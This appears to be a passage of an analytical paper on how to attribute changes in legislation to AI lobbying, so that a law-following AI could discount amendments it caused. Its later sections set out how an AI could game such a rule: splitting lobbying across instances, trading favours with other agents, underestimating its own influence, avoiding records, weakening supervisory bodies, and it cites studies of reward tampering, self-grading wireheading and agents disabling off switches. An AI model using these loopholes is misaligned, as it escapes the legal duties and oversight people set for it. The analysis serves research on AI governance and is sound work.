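Separate votes would be better evidence, but they are often missing. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), Congress enacted 147 of its regular annual spending bills in 18 combined measures for fiscal years 2012 to 2024. Before the bills were combined, the House had passed 72 of the 147, and the Senate only 17. For most of these bills, there is therefore no Senate vote to show whether they would have passed alone.

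The discount could also fall on a group of provisions, which the history of a package might identify. If the logging repeal entered a budget act as part of an eight-section bill on AI agents, the AI could discount all eight sections, since they were presumably written to work together. There won't always be an obvious group, however. Many American states require each bill to deal with a single subject, but *The Single Subject Rule*, an Albany Law Review article, says courts have never found a clear and consistent definition of a single subject. It quotes the Michigan Supreme Court's remark that almost any statute could be divided into several bills.

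### Bills that the AI helped to defeat

An AI can also loosen its future constraints by stopping a new duty from becoming law. Suppose 53 members support a bill that would require agents to get approval before any irreversible action. An AI persuades four of them to vote no, and the bill fails by 49 to 52. The AI is a but-for cause of the defeat and benefits as it would from a repeal, but there is no text for it to ignore. A rule that only discounts text therefore doesn't cover successful obstruction, which gives an AI a reason to oppose duties early rather than seek their repeal later.

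The rule would have to cover baseline law that never came into force. In the example, the AI would seek approval before irreversible actions as if the bill had passed. It can usually do so without breaking any enacted law, but obeying a text that the chamber rejected is harder to defend as respect for a legislature than obeying an old statute.

It is also unclear which text to obey. Bills change as they move through committees and between chambers, and a bill that died early never reached a final version. The same problem arises when an AI weakens a bill that then passes. If it persuaded a committee to cut a new logging period from five years to one, striking the provision would leave no logging duty. The AI would instead need to follow the five-year version the committee had been considering.

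Most bills fail without any AI influence. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* records 19,315 measures introduced in the Congress of 2023–2024 and 275 completed, or 1.4 per cent. An AI that argued against a hundred typical bills would probably have prevented very few duties, so requiring it to obey all hundred would bind it to many duties that would not have become law anyway.

A bill's odds of enactment improve as it advances. Volden and Wiseman found that in each of three Congresses, 28 per cent of the House-passed bills that reached the Senate became stand-alone laws, and another 7 to 12 per cent passed inside other laws. A bill at that stage therefore has roughly a 35 to 40 per cent chance of enactment, before considering its particular supporters and opponents.

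But most failures at that stage involve no vote to recount. Between 56 and 61 per cent of the House-passed bills died without any Senate action, and only 2 to 5 per cent died on the Senate floor. An AI that persuaded one committee chair not to schedule a hearing might have changed the outcome without changing any recorded vote.

A workable rule might cover only bills that had passed a committee or a chamber, and use the last version members voted to approve. This would provide a definite text and exclude most hopeless proposals, but also any bill the AI stopped before a vote. The duty would also need an end date. Volden and Wiseman note that many bills that died on the Senate floor after clearing the House and a Senate committee became law in later Congresses, so the AI may only have delayed the duty. Once a later bill passes, the AI can follow the enacted version.

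### Later amendments built on a discounted clause

A later legislature may amend a clause that an AI is discounting. Suppose an AI caused a legislature to exempt tasks worth less than $100 from logging. Five years later, with no AI involved, a new legislature replaces "$100" with "$500". If the AI is ignoring the exemption, the statute as it reads it contains no "$100" for the amendment to replace.

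*Barr* helps decide what happens to the law that predates such a clause. Kavanaugh drew on older cases in which the court had treated an invalid amendment as "a nullity" that left the original statute standing. The ban on automated calls had also operated for more than 20 years without the exception, so it clearly could do so again. The old logging duty could easily operate without the clause too. These cases do not settle what happens to a later, valid amendment that changed the void one.

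One could borrow the requirement that the remaining law must work by itself. An amendment that only replaces "$100" with "$500" can't work without the exemption it amends, so the AI should ignore both. Voting to change a figure also doesn't show that members would have created the exemption. If the new chamber instead enacts a complete rule that no agent need log tasks worth less than $500, the rule works even under the baseline law. The AI could follow it unless there was evidence that members passed it only because they were used to the earlier exemption.

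The connection to the AI's clause weakens as the chain of amendments gets longer. If each amendment has a 70 per cent chance of depending on the one before it, and the chances are independent, the first later amendment has a 70 per cent chance of depending on the AI's clause, the second 49 per cent and the third 34 per cent. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the discount would stop after the first later amendment. The 70 per cent figure is invented, but with any figure below 100 per cent the chance eventually falls below half.

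Later duties can also depend on the clause. A privacy law might require agents to delete all records of tasks that are exempt from logging. The AI has to obey that law, so it can no longer log those tasks. This part of the discount then ends, even though the AI's influence on the exemption hasn't changed.

Sometimes the AI's influence on a clause will come to light only after the AI has relied on the clause for years. Kavanaugh wrote that nobody should be penalised for debt-collection calls made after the exception took effect and before the courts' final judgment. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *Lindenbaum v. Realgy, LLC*, a 2021 appeals court decision, raises the underlying question of whether judges who sever a provision are rewriting the statute or stating what it always meant. If a discount states what the baseline law always was, the AI should have been keeping logs all along.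 But it can't create accurate logs for past years, so it can only preserve the records it still has and start logging again.

Striking text also fails when a later chamber rewrites the whole statute and leaves out the logging duty, because there is no text to strike. The AI could follow the duty as it stood before its own amendment until a legislature considers whether agents should keep logs and decides, without the AI's help, that they need not.

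## Can an AI estimate its own effect on enacted law?

In the examples so far, the number of votes the AI moved was given. A real AI would have to estimate it, and most attribution rules require other facts too.

| Rule | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|
| But-for test | The margin, how many votes the AI moved, and how other people would have reacted without it |
| "Could have" version | The margin and the largest number of votes the AI might realistically have moved |
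| NESS test | The voting rule and whether the AI helped persuade at least one yes voter |
| Degree of responsibility | The margin, the number of moved votes, and which other votes came in blocks |
| Discount that lapses | When the amendment would have passed anyway |
| Any rule applied to AI-drafted text | Who wrote each clause and, for the but-for test, what a human drafter would have written |

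The voting rule and the margin are usually public. The rest of what an AI would need to know to estimate its effect depends on private conversations or on what people would have done in circumstances that never arose.

### What an instance, a developer and an investigator can know

A single AI instance has access to its instructions, its own conversations and whatever it can look up. If a legislator tells it that she has changed her mind, that is some evidence that her vote has shifted, though she may just be being polite or may change her mind again before the vote. The instance rarely has information about what her colleagues, constituents and other lobbyists told her. It may also have stopped running weeks before the chamber voted.

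A developer with usage records could search many conversations at once and might find that ten legislators' offices had discussed the amendment with its model. The developer couldn't see those offices' conversations with a rival's model, or with private copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. And if a staff member pasted an answer into a memo, the developer wouldn't know who read it.

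An outside investigator could interview legislators, compare drafts and, with enough legal authority, demand records from several companies. But the interviews would happen after the vote, when legislators may have forgotten what persuaded them or may prefer not to say that an AI did.

None of these three can observe how a member would have voted without hearing the AI's argument, because she votes only once. The best substitute is a record of where she stood beforehand. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) quotes a lobbyist whose organisation began one campaign by sorting the US House of Representatives into 223 firm opponents, 131 firm supporters and 81 members with mixed positions. After contacting the last two groups, it sorted the members again. If a list like this showed four members as opponents on Monday and supporters on Friday, and the AI had spoken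 to them on Wednesday, it would be reasonable to suspect that the AI had changed their minds. But a party whip who called them on Thursday could also have done so. Organisations also generally share such lists only with their allies.

### Ten contacts and a 54–47 vote

Suppose an amendment passes a 101-member chamber by 54 to 47, after an AI contacted ten of the members who voted for it. The amendment would still have passed if three of those members had voted no, so the AI changed the outcome only if it switched at least four of the ten votes from no to yes.

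If the AI moved each of the ten members with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it moved exactly k of them is C(10,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of ten. The chance that the AI was decisive is the sum of these chances for k from four to ten.

| Chance that each contact was moved | Expected moved votes | Chance that the AI was decisive | Chance that it moved at least one | Expected degree of responsibility |
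|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 12% | 89% | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 35% | 97% | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 62% | 99% | 0.78 |

The but-for verdict changes from unlikely to likely within a range of probabilities that nobody could confidently narrow. Even perfect knowledge of one similar campaign would hardly help. If an AI had earlier moved exactly three of ten contacts, the chance of that result would have been 20 per cent if its probability of moving each contact was 0.2, 27 per cent if it was 0.3 and 21 per cent if it was 0.4. The NESS verdict is much less sensitive, because one moved vote is enough and the AI very probably moved at least one at all three probabilities.

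The calculation requires the chance that a member who voted yes did so because of the conversation, which is easily confused with the chance that a conversation persuades a member. Suppose the AI raises a member's chance of voting yes from 50 to 70 per cent and never turns a yes into a no. Then 20 of every 70 yes votes, or 29 per cent, are due to the conversation. If the AI instead raises the chance from 90 to 95 per cent, only 5 of every 95 yes votes are. The AI has a 31 per cent chance of having been decisive after ten contacts of the first kind, and about a one in 800 chance after ten of the second.

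An AI can't tell from a list of its contacts which kind they were, but lobbyists tend to talk to people who already agree with them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that most lobbying consists of working with allied officials. Serlin and You found in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (2025) that more conservative groups tend to lobby members of Congress from more conservative districts. If the AI chose its ten contacts the way human lobbyists do, many of them would probably have voted yes anyway.

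### When members change their minds together

The ten members may not have decided independently. Some may share a staff adviser or follow the same colleague. If the AI sent them all the same memo, a mistake in it could have discouraged all of them. In the next table, the members either decide separately or belong to groups in which the AI persuades everyone or no one.

| Chance that each contact was moved | Ten separate decisions | Two groups of five | One group of ten |
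|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 64% | 40% |

Within each row, the expected number of moved votes stays the same, but the chance that the AI was decisive varies. At 0.3, the AI was more likely than not decisive if the members formed two groups, because winning either group was enough. It was probably not decisive if they decided separately or all moved together. Treating members as independent understates the AI's chance of being decisive when each member was hard to persuade, and can overstate it when each was easy to persuade.

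An AI that estimated only the average number of votes it changed could not apply the but-for test. It would also need to know which legislators influence one another.

### Three ways to measure a lobbyist's influence

Political scientists have worked on the same estimation problem for human lobbyists for decades. Dür (2008) describes three main methods in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*.

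Researchers who use process tracing reconstruct the steps between a lobbying effort and a decision. They establish what a group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and how far the result matched its wishes. One well-known study credited an association of European industrialists with helping to pass the Single European Act, partly because the group had access to the main decision-makers and its ideas appeared in their decisions. The method depends on finding evidence for every step. If the important meeting took place in private, a researcher may wrongly conclude that nothing happened, so Dür expects the method to underestimate influence.

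Researchers can instead ask a group, its rivals or outside experts how influential the group is. This is fairly simple and can in principle cover every route to influence, but it measures what people believe. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür reports that in European trade policy, campaigning organisations and business lobbyists complain about each other's power. An AI's report on its own influence would be the same type of evidence, and the AI may have a stake in the answer.

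The remaining method, preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what it got. It can detect the results of secret lobbying, because researchers only have to look at the outcome. It also gives groups credit for luck, so a company that wanted a repeal and did nothing would score as well as the agent that won the votes for it. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) notes that little is known about how often groups reach their goals without actively lobbying, which researchers would need to know to correct the scores. Dür expects this method to overestimate influence and suggests combining it with process tracing, though he admits that researchers may then have to reconcile conflicting answers.

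The methods can disagree sharply. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) applied all the measures except process tracing to data from a survey of 312 organisations with a stake in Swiss energy policy. Organisations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and others rated them as more influential too, but they were less likely to get the policies they wanted. Their spending may not have caused this, since wealthy organisations might take on harder fights or ask for more than they expect to get. A developer could therefore make the same AI look influential or ineffective by choosing the measure.

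Preference attainment also depends on the starting point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that estimates of success change when researchers account for the reversion point, the policy that would apply if the proposal failed. For an amendment, the reversion point is the old text, which may differ from the baseline law.

### What large studies have found

Most famous lobbying stories are about lobbyists who won. To avoid relying on these, Baumgartner and colleagues asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. They collected 98 issues this way, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

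Policy changed on only 41 per cent of the issues. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with more resources won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to chance. One campaign to abolish a 3 per cent tax on telephone bills had money, public support, nearly 100 allied groups and no organised opposition. The House passed the bill with two votes against it, but the Senate ran out of time, the budget surplus then disappeared, and the tax remained in place.

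These results give an AI reason not to assume that effort produces law. But it also can't conclude that it changed nothing merely because rich campaigns on average do no better than poor ones. When one side starts to look likely to win, its rivals often mobilise, and two strong campaigns can cancel out, though each might have stopped the other from winning.

Experiments avoid part of this problem. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with three lobbyists who gave information about real bills to randomly chosen members of two American state legislatures. Because the choice was random, the members who heard from a lobbyist were similar on average to those who didn't, so the second group shows roughly how the first would have acted without lobbying. In four experiments, the researchers found no sign that lobbyists made members more likely to support the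 bills.

In the first of these experiments, the most interesting for AI, a volunteer who campaigned for veterans briefed some members, and an employee of the legislature gave the same information to others. Members publicly sponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills that the volunteer briefed them on, 26.7 per cent of those that the employee briefed them on, and 16.3 per cent of the rest. Much of the gap arose because the employee happened to get more popular bills, and adjusting for this reduced the employee's estimated effect to about four percentage points. Still, it seems that members trusted the employee more than a lobbyist. An AI that a member's own staff consult may be more like the employee, even if the same model would persuade nobody when writing for a company.

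But all these experiments measured public support, through sponsorship or posts on Twitter, rather than votes. Serlin and You studied votes in Congress. They built a statistical model of how members would have voted without lobbying, and estimated that lobbying had a real but modest effect. Both the votes without lobbying and the contacts between lobbyists and legislators are estimates, though. American law doesn't require lobbyists to name the legislators they contact, so Serlin and You inferred the contacts from the lobbyists' campaign donations.

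### The records missing from SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two AI safety laws show how much an investigator could not find, even when companies are widely known to have lobbied. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both apply to developers of advanced AI models.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, California's legislators weakened SB 53 shortly before passing it. They reduced fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed reporting duties and removed a requirement for outside audits. Technology lobbyists had told the bill's main sponsor, Scott Wiener, that they disliked earlier versions. Wiener did not respond to a public-records request about his contacts with industry, and legislative officials withheld the documents under a state-law exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. Anyone can see what changed by comparing the drafts,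 but people outside the negotiations cannot establish who asked for each change or what Wiener would have accepted without that request.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it soon afterwards. New York calls this kind of agreement a chapter amendment, and the negotiators don't have to disclose its details. The resulting text ran to 455 lines, more than twice the length of the original act, and took large sections from California's SB 53. Under one change, which took only 12 lines of California's text, companies would mostly have to report dangerous incidents only after deaths, injuries or very large losses, instead of warning regulators in advance.

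The act's sponsor in the state senate, Andrew Gounardes, said that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach, and that he had felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Process tracing relies on testimony like this, and it is fairly good evidence of how the text reached New York, but it doesn't show why the governor's office insisted. Wealthy opponents of the act were running advertisements and a political fund at the time, though the office might also have wanted the two states' rules to match.

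The public documents could have misled an investigator. Legislators received 79 letters about the original bill, and 73 of them supported it. Someone who measured influence by counting letters would have expected the supporters to get what they wanted.

The San Francisco Public Press does not report that AI systems lobbied for any of these changes. If one had, the same gaps would have hidden it, because there would be no vote count for a private negotiation and no list of the people the AI had spoken to. The AI's influence would also have reached New York through California's text, even if the AI had never contacted anyone there.

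Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin record the positions that organisations take on proposals. Butler and Miller (2022) used this data in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, but they note that few legislatures systematically publish lobbying activity for each bill. An investigator could learn from such a register that a company had supported the logging repeal, but would need a more detailed one to learn that the company's AI agent had made the case to ten members.

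### Many copies and private conversations

Suppose ten instances of one model each contacted one of the ten supporters. None was a but-for cause by itself, as with the four instances in the modified version B. At a probability of 0.3, the model as a whole still had a 35 per cent chance of being decisive, but no instance could calculate this without information about the other nine conversations.

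Somebody also has to establish which conversations belong together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and months later the police trace illegal network access to the house. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection. The paper distinguishes between linking an AI's action to a responsible human and telling one AI agent from another. A discount rule may need both, since the investigator has to find the campaign's owner and decide which agents must keep logging.

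Developers could pool their records to get a fuller count, but those records would include citizens' political conversations and the private doubts of legislators' staff. A combined file would also show which legislators had changed their minds and which arguments had persuaded them, making it extremely useful to lobbyists. Even an honest investigation might discourage people from asking chatbots about bills.

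Companies could share totals instead of conversations, though this would make the estimate less accurate. If three developers each report that their AI contacted ten members, the AIs may have reached anywhere from ten to 30 members in total, depending on how much the lists overlap. Cryptographic methods can count that overlap without revealing the names, which would show how many members the AIs reached but not how many they influenced.

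Some influence might not appear in any list of lobbying contacts. Nay warned in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) that AI systems without goals of their own could nudge policy through slow, uncoordinated drift. If a model's summaries of bills were slightly slanted against keeping logs, no instance would have lobbied anyone, and an instance's honest report of its own conduct would list no lobbying. Someone would have to compare many summaries to find the slant.

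### Why good forecasts aren't enough

An AI might try to avoid these gaps by forecasting the chance that an amendment would pass without its help and using that as the baseline. People would want to check its forecasting record before trusting the estimate.

In an early test of AI prediction about legislation, Nay asked a language model whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies and how confident it was. The model was right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for always answering no. It gave a confidence above 90 per cent for 433 of its 485 answers, but only 79 per cent of those were right. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to their performance. Nay could discover that the model was overconfident because somebody had already labelled each bill as relevant or not.

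A vote can test a forecast that an amendment will pass, but not an estimate of whether it would have passed without the AI. Suppose an AI lobbies for 100 amendments, and two forecasting models each give every amendment a 70 per cent chance of passing. Seventy pass, so both models look well calibrated. One model puts the chance of passing without the AI at 65 per cent, and the other puts it at 20 per cent. The first model's figures imply that about five more amendments passed because of the AI, and the second's imply about 50. Both models get the same score for their forecasts, and the 100 votes cannot show which is right about the AI's effect.

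Forecasts for amendments on which no AI lobbied can be checked, and they test part of what the AI needs to know. But those amendments may differ from the ones on which AIs do lobby. Baumgartner and colleagues observe that groups commit resources according to their chances of success and what their rivals are doing. If AI agents concentrate on close contests, a model could predict the amendments they ignore very well and still be wrong about the contested ones.

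A better check is an experiment in which a developer has its agents leave out a random half of the members they would otherwise contact, then compares the votes of the two groups. However, members talk to one another, so some of the AI's arguments would reach the half it didn't contact. The groups would also be small. With about 50 members in each and a close vote, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 20 percentage points, so if the estimated effect were 30 points, the true effect could be anywhere from 10 to 50.

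Combining many votes would reduce this error, but it would give only an average across them. An AI could learn that it usually sways three of every ten members it contacts and still not know whether it swayed three or four in the 54–47 vote.

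## How could an AI exploit the attribution rule?

An AI that honestly misjudges its influence will sometimes drop duties it should have kept, but it will also keep some it could have dropped. An AI that exploits the rule will err only by dropping duties, and it can do this without planning to. If a developer trains an agent to earn money and it earns more without a duty, training will tend to favour whatever leads to a verdict of "not caused". An owner could also tell the agent which campaigns to join. Arbel and colleagues argue that competent AI agents respond to legal incentives once they learn of them, even if nobody trained them to value obeying the law for its own sake. If so, they would probably respond to gaps in a discount rule too.

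### Reward tampering

The closest technical problem is reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the task a designer intends from the reward function, the program that scores the agent. An agent tampers if it inappropriately influences the scoring process, for example by rewriting the program or steering the feedback people use to correct it. In their example, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can get the program corrected by visiting the user, or it can change the program itself. An agent that simply maximises its score changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.

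For a law-following AI, the statute resembles the scoring program, and the legislature resembles the user who corrects it. Repealing the logging duty makes forbidden conduct acceptable, much as altering the program makes rocks valuable. But Everitt and colleagues count influence as tampering only if it breaks the conditions under which the user expects the program to end up correct, such as the condition that the agent doesn't avoid the user. Legislatures rarely set such conditions for lobbying, and often invite arguments from anyone a law affects. Lawful persuasion may therefore not be tampering by that definition, even though it gives the AI a similar opportunity to change the rules it follows.

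*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites research documenting AI agents that interfered with the checks used to score them instead of doing the task.

### What each rule leaves uncovered

The but-for test doesn't attribute an amendment to an AI if other causes would have produced the amendment anyway. An AI can exploit this when those causes are other AIs, as with the two rival agents. Each agent then has a reason to avoid campaigns it would have to win alone and to join those where another AI is already changing votes.

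Agents could also trade favours. If one agent has to keep logs and another has to undergo inspections, each could lobby against the other's duty. Neither would directly cause the repeal it benefits from. If they had an explicit deal, each would still be a but-for cause of its own relief, because the other would not have lobbied without the deal. A habit of returning favours would have the same effect and be much harder to prove.

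The NESS test has the opposite weakness, because an AI can become a cause too easily. Suppose 70 members already support a new duty to get approval for large payments, and an AI that would be better off without the duty persuades a 71st to support it. The AI is now a NESS cause of the duty. If its instructions are to act as if amendments it caused had never passed, persuading that one member releases it from a rule that still binds its competitors. The but-for test would not release it, since the duty already had enough votes. The AI's degree of responsibility would be only 1/21, because 20 other members would have to switch before the 71st member's vote mattered.

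An AI can exploit a threshold by spreading its influence over many amendments. Suppose the rule ignores any amendment that the AI had less than a 20 per cent chance of deciding. An AI that joins campaigns for ten amendments, with a 15 per cent chance of deciding each, never has to discount any of them. If the chances are independent, it still has an 80 per cent chance of deciding at least one.

A rule that applies to single provisions gives an AI a reason to leave the logging clause alone and seek changes elsewhere in the bill, such as a narrower definition of "agent" or a smaller budget for inspectors. If the AI can be shown to have caused the new definition, it can keep using the old one. A budget cut is harder to offset because a discount rule governs only the AI's own conduct. The AI can keep complete logs, but it can't replace the inspectors who would have read them.

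An AI that assesses its own influence has an incentive to estimate low. In the 54–47 vote, it could avoid the duty under a more-likely-than-not standard by putting the chance that it persuaded each person it contacted at 0.3 instead of 0.4, and nobody could show that 0.3 was dishonest.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested this kind of incentive by training two small language models to complete tasks and grade their own answers. When the grade determined the reward, the models learned to give themselves high grades without doing better work. On a scale from 0 to 1, grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 for news summaries, but only about 0.20 for classifying film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. An AI's influence on a vote is at least as ambiguous as the quality of a summary. Much larger models might behave differently,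 though Africa and Ting note they could also exploit the incentive more subtly.

An AI might also avoid finding out what it did. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated agent that could ask a parent whether it should become a banker or a doctor. Banking paid ten times as much. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to choose banking without asking, because it still got half the banker's reward if the question was unanswered. Similarly, an AI whose duty applies only if there is evidence of its influence has a reason not to record whom it persuaded. Putting the burden of proof on the AI removes most of the advantage of not keeping records.

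### Taking away the reason to lobby

Computer scientists have mostly tried to design agents that gain nothing by tampering, rather than detect tampering afterwards. Their work concerns reward functions and people's preferences, so applying it to statutes goes beyond what they studied.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a method in which the agent judges its plans by the current reward function, even for times when the function may have changed. In one version, the agent also ignores how such changes would affect its later behaviour, so it has no reason to alter the function or to stop people from altering it. A law-following AI built this way would plan as if the logging duty were permanent but would stop logging if the legislature repealed it, so nobody would have to decide what the AI had caused.

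This way around the attribution problem relies on a result that assumes the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. A statute binds rivals, customers and officials as well as the AI, so the AI could benefit from how a repeal changes their behaviour. Its owner could also order it to lobby and then benefit from the results.

Another method is closer to baseline law. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the reward itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that would have been written had nobody switched it on, what it writes itself doesn't affect its goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar agent, which uses the reward function that would have existed had it followed a fixed, safe policy.

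They also warn that the agent may ignore a genuine correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose an AI truthfully reports that hospital logs are exposing patients' records, and the legislature then ends the logging duty for hospitals. It would not have done so without the report, so the AI has to keep creating the logs that exposed the records.

A weaker safeguard would require only that the AI not change the expected outcome. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess-playing agent to show why this isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent's goal is for white or black to win, and the agent plays that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goals so that it has to make the other colour win. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier. An AI could likewise leave the average chance of repeal unchanged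 while helping repeals to pass when a duty is expensive and to fail when it is cheap. Someone who checked only how often repeals passed would miss this.

An agent with no incentive to influence people may still do so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give political beliefs as an example of something an agent should not use as a means to an end. Their method scores the agent as if those beliefs had developed as they would have after a default action, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. It might still change them as a side effect, for example if its summaries are slightly slanted. Farquhar and colleagues add that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects this method must separate.

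*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies the same problem for preferences that change over time. In one example, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 by his original preferences but +100 each time once he believes them. A system that scores each step by the preferences Bob holds at that step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. An AI that always follows current law has a similar reason to spend resources on lobbying now to gain more freedom later.

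Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including one based on how preferences would have changed if the AI had done nothing. All eight either allowed unwanted influence or were so cautious that inaction was often the only acceptable choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepted a no-intervention baseline for limiting manipulation, but found it inadequate where people's existing preferences lead to harm, such as discrimination. The same problem arises with legislation, because the law that would have existed without the AI may be a bad one that the AI helped to improve. Aligning the AI to a fixed target does not solve this either, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises methods that adopt a fixed set of values and fail to account for changes in society.

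### Would the remedies work?

Counting all copies of a model together stops a developer from dividing a campaign among many instances, but it doesn't cover rival models, and it lets a company burden a competitor. If two companies use the same model, one could have its copy lobby for repeal of the logging requirement and then switch to another model. The competitor's agents would still have to log, while the lobbying company's new agents would not. Applying the discount to any agents the lobbying company uses later would remove much of this advantage.

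An AI that examined its four conversations in version B one at a time would find that none of them mattered, just as no single instance mattered when four instances shared the work. Judging the AI's whole policy, meaning its overall way of choosing what to do, involves removing all four conversations at once, along with those of any other copy that follows the same policy.

The result depends on what replaces the policy. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several baselines in simple simulated worlds. When they penalised agents for any change from the starting state, some agents took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. An AI penalised for any change to the old statute would have a reason to block other people's amendments.

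Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this, but causes a different problem. In another test, agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Some then put it back to be smashed, because it would have broken if they had never acted. An AI could exploit the same comparison by persuading a legislature to adopt a logging duty and later to repeal it. The law would then be the same as if the AI had never acted, so the AI would have nothing to discount. But members might have given up another safeguard in the meantime because they were relying on the logs.

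It seems better to remove all of the AI's work on one amendment while leaving its earlier campaigns in place. This would cover the four conversations and the later repeal, but not backup causes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash that spills the coffee anyway, so a penalty based on inaction ignores any coffee the agent spills. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a baseline to exclude outcomes the agent didn't cause, but leaves open how to choose one.

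A rule could instead count only influence that the AI intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goals. Under that definition, the rule would exempt many harmless answers to citizens, but also slanted summaries that served no goal of the AI.

**Discounting only changes that loosen the AI's duties** closes the gap in the NESS test completely, because helping to pass a restriction would never release the AI from it. But it isn't always obvious whether a change loosens a duty. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines rules that AI agents wrote for AIs. One clause lets an agent use at most 2 per cent of its computing power each day to copy itself. This loosens the agent's duties if the old law banned copying, but tightens them if the old law set no limit. The AI can avoid classifying the clause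 by doing only what both the enacted law and the baseline law allow. If the old law banned copying, it would not copy itself at all. If the old law set no limit, it would stay within the 2 per cent.

Some changes help an AI by restricting other people. For example, a clause could give each AI an encrypted workspace to which it alone holds the keys. This may not relax any of the AI's duties, but it would make the AI much harder to supervise. Krakovna and colleagues found a related problem when they penalised agents only for reducing what they could still achieve. With an inaction baseline, these agents disabled their off switch, whereas agents penalised for changes in either direction did not. But penalising every change can also discourage useful ones. A one-directional discount should therefore count weaker supervision as a loosening, even if the AI's duties stay the same.

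If an outside body decides attribution, the AI no longer judges its own case, but the body should be wary of relying on the AI's account of what it did. When Africa and Ting based the reward on an outside measure instead of the models' own grades, the excess in the grades for summaries fell from about 0.92 to 0.55. They attribute the remaining excess to overconfidence, but warn that a more capable model might also inflate its grades because of later consequences, such as whether people decide to deploy it. Tests of the AI's conduct have limits too, since Kolt notes that current agents often recognise evaluations and behave differently during them.

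An AI could also lobby to weaken the body or to change the attribution rule. Everitt and colleagues address a similar problem, in which agents might tamper with how people's corrections reach the reward function. They suggest that such agents should follow the correction process as it currently stands. For a discount rule, this would mean judging any change to the rule by the version in force before the change. An AI that had helped take away the body's power to demand records would still have to supply them, although this would accomplish little if the same amendment had also cut the staff who examined them.

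## Which attribution rule could an AI actually apply?

The table compares how four attribution rules handle four kinds of influence. It also compares them on what a usable rule needs: obtainable facts, a definite answer, resistance to manipulation, and errors people could tolerate. The last two rules produce numbers, so the table assumes that an AI discounts an amendment if its own degree of responsibility, or its own chance of having decided the result, is at least 1/5.

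| | But-for test | NESS test | Degree of responsibility | Chance of having been decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overdetermined vote** (56–45, two rival agents moved four votes each) | Neither agent is a cause | Both are causes | Both discount it (1/2 or 1/3 each) | Neither discounts it, if the counts are certain |
| **Shifted margin** (60–41, the AI moved four votes) | Not a cause | A cause | No discount (1/7) | No discount, if the count is certain |
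| **AI-drafted clause** (the AI persuaded nobody) | A cause of the clause if no human would have written it | A cause | Depends on how the model treats the human who might have written it | Depends on the chance that no human would have written it |
| **Diffuse opinion** (ten chatbots move a district from 49 to 53 per cent) | None is a cause of the member's vote | All are causes | No discount (1/8 each) | Nobody can estimate it reliably |
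| **Can the AI get the facts?** | It knows the margin but seldom the moved votes | Usually | It also needs to know which votes came in blocks | It also needs to know which members influence one another |
| **Is the answer definite?** | Yes, given the facts | Yes, and nearly always "a cause" | Only with a threshold | Only with a threshold |
| **Does it resist manipulation?** | Poorly, since AIs can supply each other's spare votes | Well, if the discount covers only loosened duties | Poorly, since many agents can split the work | Poorly, since an AI can estimate low |
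| **Are its errors tolerable?** | Not when several AIs lobby and all go free | Only where keeping a needless duty is cheap | Mostly, for recorded votes | Yes, if the threshold reflects what each error costs |

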